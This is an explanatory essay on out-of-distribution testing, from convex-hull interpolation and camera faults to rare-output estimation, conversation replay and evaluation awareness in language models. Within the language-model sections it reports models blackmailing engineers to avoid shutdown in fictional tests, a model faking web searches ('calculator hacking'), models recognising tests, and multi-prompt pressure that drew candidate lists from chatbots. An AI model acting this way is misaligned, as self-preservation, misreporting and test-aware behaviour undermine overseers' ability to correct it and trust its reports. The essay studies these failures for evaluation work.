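Under one definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of its training examples and extrapolates otherwise. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest.

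Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of *N* earlier ones approaches 1 if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and 0 if *N* is smaller. That threshold is about 10^13 examples for 100 dimensions and about 10^115 for MNIST's 784.

Real images aren't uniform draws from a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked actual datasets. They took random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network calculates for each image. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell within the hull of a million training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30 features, only 1% did.

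A tiny change can put an image outside the convex hull of the training images. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, a digit with a very slightly grey corner is outside. The hull also contains invalid images. The average of a training 3 and a training 7 is inside, but it looks like two half-transparent digits overlaid and has no correct label. A validator that accepted only images inside the hull would therefore reject nearly all readable digits and accept some meaningless blends.

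In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to eight or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training data. The two results are compatible because hull membership depends on the coordinates. For example, a point between two others on a curve is off the straight line that joins them, but straightening the curve puts it on that line.

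Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that all test images lie outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

Most images drawn from the training distribution lie outside the convex hull of the training data, but they still count as in-distribution for testing. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution. Handling new handwritten digits therefore involves extrapolation in the geometric sense, as handling fog or static does, but good results on the digits don't show that a network can handle the other two. The hull is more useful when the input is a few sensor readings. *An Extended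 Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces its use as a limit for neural networks to 1994, but warns that it may be too conservative for data with many dimensions.

### A rule for choosing tests

An input outside the training distribution needs a test if it can reach the system in use and the tester can state the required response, which may be to refuse the input. A failure on an input that can't reach the system does no harm, and without a required response the tester can't judge whether the system passed. If there are too many such inputs to test, the tester can start with those that are likely to occur or on which a failure would do the most damage. Testers won't think of every such input in advance, so they should keep adding cases from incidents and data collected in operation.

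The vans will encounter fog, so the sign reader needs tests in it. The network should give the right label if a person can read the sign in the photograph, and otherwise the system should abstain. The tester should photograph signs in real fog of several densities and report the results for each density separately, because the glass blur experiment suggests that good results in dense fog don't guarantee good results in light fog. Synthetic fog is useful for finding faults early, but the tester has to compare it with real fog before using it to estimate a failure rate.

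Cameras fail, so the system also needs a test with a dead camera. Any road sign is a wrong answer to a black image, so the system must report a fault and stop relying on that camera. A plausible answer doesn't show that the camera works. In Saxena and colleagues' benchmark, the models still answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image removed. The tester should disconnect the camera and check the whole system, and also try a camera that keeps sending its last good picture. Each copy of that picture looks normal, so a detector that scores one image at a time can't catch the fault, but a simple program that compares successive images can. Lohn lists front and rear camera outages as examples of the second-lowest of four automotive safety levels, which corresponds to roughly 10^-7 failures per hour. Automation may raise such ratings, Lohn adds, because a driver is less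 available to take over.

**Uniform noise.** A working camera will practically never produce an image in which every pixel is independently random. If the van's network receives images only from its own camera, testing its labels on such noise is pointless. A damaged cable might still produce something like static. The system should then report a fault, and the tester can check this with realistic examples of damaged signals. Anyone can send noise to an online service that accepts uploaded pictures, so the service should refuse such files without crashing. A few tests can check this, though random noise is a poor way to find rare crashes and numerical errors. The tester should report the results of all these tests separately from the failure rate on road signs.

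The tester should include deliberately altered signs, because anyone can put stickers on a sign. If people can still read the original sign, the network should too. The tester needs to state what the attacker can do, such as cover up to 10% of the sign, and then search for the most harmful alteration within that limit. If 10,000 random sticker patterns cause no failures, the upper bound of 3 × 10^-4 on the failure rate applies only to random patterns, not to those an attacker searches for. A search that finds no failures is also limited evidence, because an attacker may use a better method. If someone replaces the whole sign with a convincing one showing a different speed limit, the network should read the new sign, and the van needs a map or another source to detect the change.

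## Language models: test prompts and real use

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Such a model accepts about 10^187 different inputs of 40 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

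An image of random static has no correct label in a digit task, but a chatbot can respond well to gibberish by asking what the user meant. It can also correct a false premise or refuse a dangerous request. Almost every prompt therefore has an acceptable reply and counts as a valid input. Ordinary software is similar, because its specification includes an error response for inputs it can't use. But nobody can write a chatbot's full specification. Many replies to one prompt are acceptable, so the oracle is usually a person or a second model with a list of criteria.

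### Two training distributions and a changing input

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. They then train it to behave as an assistant, using example conversations and tasks scored by a program or another model. A prompt can be typical of the pretraining text and still be unlike anything in the later training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that they attribute mainly to such a gap. Nearly all of the training for harmless behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Anthropic then tested the models in fictional dilemmas where they acted on their own through tools, and the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on patterns learned in pretraining, including those from science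 fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, the models misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The operational distribution is also harder to describe than it is for a camera. The input includes the system prompt (a developer's instructions, which users normally don't see), descriptions of the available tools, and everything so far in the conversation. A model that works as an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result becomes part of the next input, as do the model's own replies. Replacing the model therefore changes the operational distribution, even if users behave exactly as before.

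### Where the partial-function view helps and where it strains

The idea of a partial function still works well for narrow tasks. For example, a question about a voter registration deadline has one right answer, and a tester can say which questions the test covers. The Claude 4 case suggests that the idea also applies to later training. The model's good behaviour in chats was little evidence of how it would behave with tools, because the training examples hardly constrained its tool use.

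It works less well for predicting which prompts will cause errors. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that the accuracy of GPT models depended heavily on how probable the correct output was as text, even in tasks with no element of chance. The paper predicted that the probability of the input would have a weaker effect, since networks can often generalise to inputs they haven't encountered. A detector that flags unusual prompts could therefore miss an ordinary request whose correct answer is an improbable string of words.

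The training data is so large that it is also hard to tell what is outside it. With the developer's permission, a tester can check whether a type of conversation appears in the later training data, but few people can search the pretraining text for everything similar to a given prompt.

### One in a million, a billion times

A program usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a good reply once and a bad one the next time. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reply to prompt *x* shows some unwanted behaviour. The rate of that behaviour under an operational distribution *P* is then

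R(P) = E[ *p*(*x*) | *x* drawn from P ]

Suppose the rate is 10^-6. The probability that the behaviour doesn't appear in 10,000 independent tests is

(1 − 10^-6)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, the expected number of occurrences in a billion queries is 1,000. Language models in use process billions of queries a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, so that many occurrences could happen daily. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 tests in which the behavior never occurs support an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4 on its probability, which would allow 300,000 occurrences in a billion queries.

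The same average rate of a behaviour can involve very different risks. Every prompt might trigger the behaviour one time in a million, in which case the tester can take any prompt and sample replies to it repeatedly. Alternatively, one prompt in a million might trigger it every time, and the tester then has to find that prompt. A user might also find it and use it repeatedly.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

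Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem. They chose a distribution of inputs and a target token, and asked how often the model would rank that token first. Plain sampling can't distinguish a true probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, because it almost always returns an estimate of zero in both cases.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. It used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn independently. For each model and distribution, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the model output each token, then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

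One approach was importance sampling, the density-ratio correction that fails for uniformly random images. It worked better here because Wu and Hilton could choose the sampling distribution. They used gradients to find which input tokens raised the target's score, and made those tokens more common in their samples.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton's main version works on the list of numbers in the model just before the output:

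1. It records this list for *n* random inputs.
2. It splits each list into a part along one direction that favours the target token and a remainder.
3. It combines every such part with every remainder, which gives *n*² artificial lists.
4. It counts the share of these that would make the model output the target.

With *n* = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of 10^-9. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and in a real model they may not.

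Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the search can't find a triggering input, and that case should worry testers most.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this comparison relied on information a tester of a real system wouldn't have. Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a way of scoring estimates that can handle zeros, and a new estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and generates variations on them. It might estimate a probability of 10^-6 by multiplying the probabilities of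 six stages, each one in ten.

The new estimator was more accurate than extrapolation by recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally, and the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily. That bias may be useful to someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures. All of these experiments concern a single output token from a very small model, so they don't show that anyone can estimate how often a current chatbot will do something like delete a user's files.

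### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues used larger models and more realistic prompts. They call *p*(*x*) the elicitation probability of a prompt. It is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a prompt that a model refuses 99 times in 100 may have an elicitation probability of 1%.

Their method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one prompt in *n*. They convert each probability *p* to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*) and assume that, for rare prompts, the score of *Q*(*n*) increases linearly with log *n*, which means −log *Q*(*n*) falls by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest scores.

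Suppose that the riskiest 1% of prompts in a test set have elicitation probabilities above 10^-8, and the riskiest 0.1% above 10^-4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold step in rarity, as it did from -8 to -4, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^-2, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^-1. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures, but one user among the next 100,000 could have a one-in-ten chance of getting a harmful reply.

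To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of four models would answer with a particular harmful text, then used small subsets of the requests to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores.

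In another experiment, they varied the system prompt instead, generating 100,000 prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely the model was to choose an answer that, for example, increased its own power. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

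The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. A forecast based on one prompt generator applies to further prompts from that generator, but not to attackers who adapt their requests to the model's replies. The largest experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

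### Choosing which prompts to label

Many prompts have no reference answer, so a tester has to pay people to judge the replies. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clotho*, present a tool that decides which prompts are worth that expense before the model generates any output. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects a large pool of unlabelled prompts for one task.
2. Clotho runs a model on each prompt and records its hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally while reading the prompt.
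3. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, to these numbers and uses it to choose informative prompts for people to label.
4. It ranks the remaining prompts by how likely the model is to fail on them.

Clotho works much like the detectors that measure distance in feature space, except that it compares an input with prompts from the same task that people have already judged, rather than with the training data.

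Across eight tasks and three openly available models, Clotho's ranking had an AUROC of 0.716 after people had labelled 5.4% of the inputs on average. This is too weak for approving or rejecting individual prompts in operation, but it helps testers find faults. Scores learned from the open models also worked for commercial models whose hidden states the tester can't read. The 100 highest-ranked prompts revealed 126.8% more failures than 100 random ones, or about 23 failures for every ten found by random selection.

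As with tests found by a search, the share of failures among those 100 prompts does not estimate the failure rate in real use. To estimate that rate, a tester could label random prompts from every part of the ranking and weight each part's results by its share of real use.

Similar methods use hidden states to predict whether a model will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that a question's difficulty depends on who attempts it and on what counts as success. For example, a question that is hard to answer in one attempt may be easy when several are allowed. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) tested its method only on single questions and says the method may need changes for conversations.

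### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can draw tests from its actual traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Three of them had written about such tests, under the name "production evaluations", in December 2025. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
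2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader model label every reply for each known kind, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

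For GPT-5.4, the researchers used replayed conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives, one of which was OpenAI's set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before. Among comparable categories whose rates changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7.

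The other alternative was to assume that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Replay was more accurate than this on 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the study's main hypothesis failed. Many rates had barely changed, which made the assumption hard to beat. Eleven categories had changed by at least half, and replay had the smaller error in eight of those.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. If the replay had been perfect, changes in users' conversations would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

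Tools make an accurate replay harder because the files and websites that the old model used may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems is risky. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had only basic information, a judge mistook its output for the real record 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

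Replay is likely to miss very rare behaviour. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The study's search for new kinds of misbehaviour was designed to detect those that occur in more than roughly three per 100,000 replies. Misbehaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Testing from outside: chatbots and the 2026 election

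Outside testers rarely have a company's conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, at least for OpenAI's models, which also produced the WildChat conversations.

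Testers can also build prompts from other records of what people ask. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools with questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

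NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that report, Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their testing through an API, the interface that software developers use. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

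The objection is reasonable in principle. A question sent through an API may arrive without the system prompt that the company adds on its own website, so the model receives a different input for the same question. Anthropic also said it had recently changed those default instructions to improve answers to requests for voting advice. The testers' comparison is the right kind of reply, and it makes the interface a less likely explanation for Claude's high error rate. To settle the matter, they would need to publish the number of paired questions and the error rate in each interface.

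The 13.9% also depends on how the testers combined the chatbots' results. Unless they weighted each chatbot by its number of users, the figure isn't the error rate that voters faced. People may also phrase chatbot questions differently from Google searches, usually with more detail.

NPR ran a separate test in which reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including one in which the user claimed to be "in a hurry", all but Google's Gemini gave some users a list of candidates. Every chatbot would have passed a test with one message per conversation. OpenAI objected that the experiment tried to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both points concern how often the failure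 occurs, but the test still shows that it can occur. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 requests in ten million conversations.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Test prompts often look different from real ones. To measure this, Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for discussion of how its work was being checked.

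| Source of the prompts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of coding | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

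The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

These figures give a lower limit on the total variation distance between the test distribution and real use. Inputs that look like a test have a probability of 0.9999 under the scheming tests and 0.054 under real traffic, so the distance is at least 0.946. With a distance this large, the general bound linking the two failure rates is consistent with almost any failure rate in use, whatever the test score.

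For example, suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts that look like real use and on none that look like tests. By the classifier's figures, it would misbehave on about 0.95% of real conversations but on one in a million of the scheming tests. The model could do this without intending to deceive, just by responding differently to a feature that nearly all of the tests have and few real prompts do.

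A model can recognise that a competition problem is a test and still have to solve it, so its score remains evidence of its mathematical ability. Recognition is most concerning in tests of conduct, where the model can easily produce the right behaviour and the test is meant to show whether it will choose to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such evaluations. This awareness can also increase during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described one training run in which signs of it rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

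The replayed conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones by this measure, which is their main advantage over written scenarios. Similar rates don't prove the distributions match, because a better classifier might detect a difference this one missed. The check is still easy to run, and testers should report its result next to the score.

### Training on cases like the test

A developer who finds a failure usually wants to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 and the fictional dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios that, like the dilemmas, gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept the responses in which the model behaved well.

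Training on about 10,000 of these only lowered the misconduct rate on the test from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But the training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits that covered other situations. The test had become part of the training distribution, so its score no longer indicated how the model would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

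Such training may also make the test easier for the model to recognise. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of one set of scenarios near the start of the later phase of its training, and in 80% by the end. Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from training data that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and doesn't face a dilemma itself. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misconduct in an older version of the automated audit. Because the dilemmas in the test differed from the training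 data, a good score was still evidence that the model's behaviour had improved in situations it wasn't trained on.
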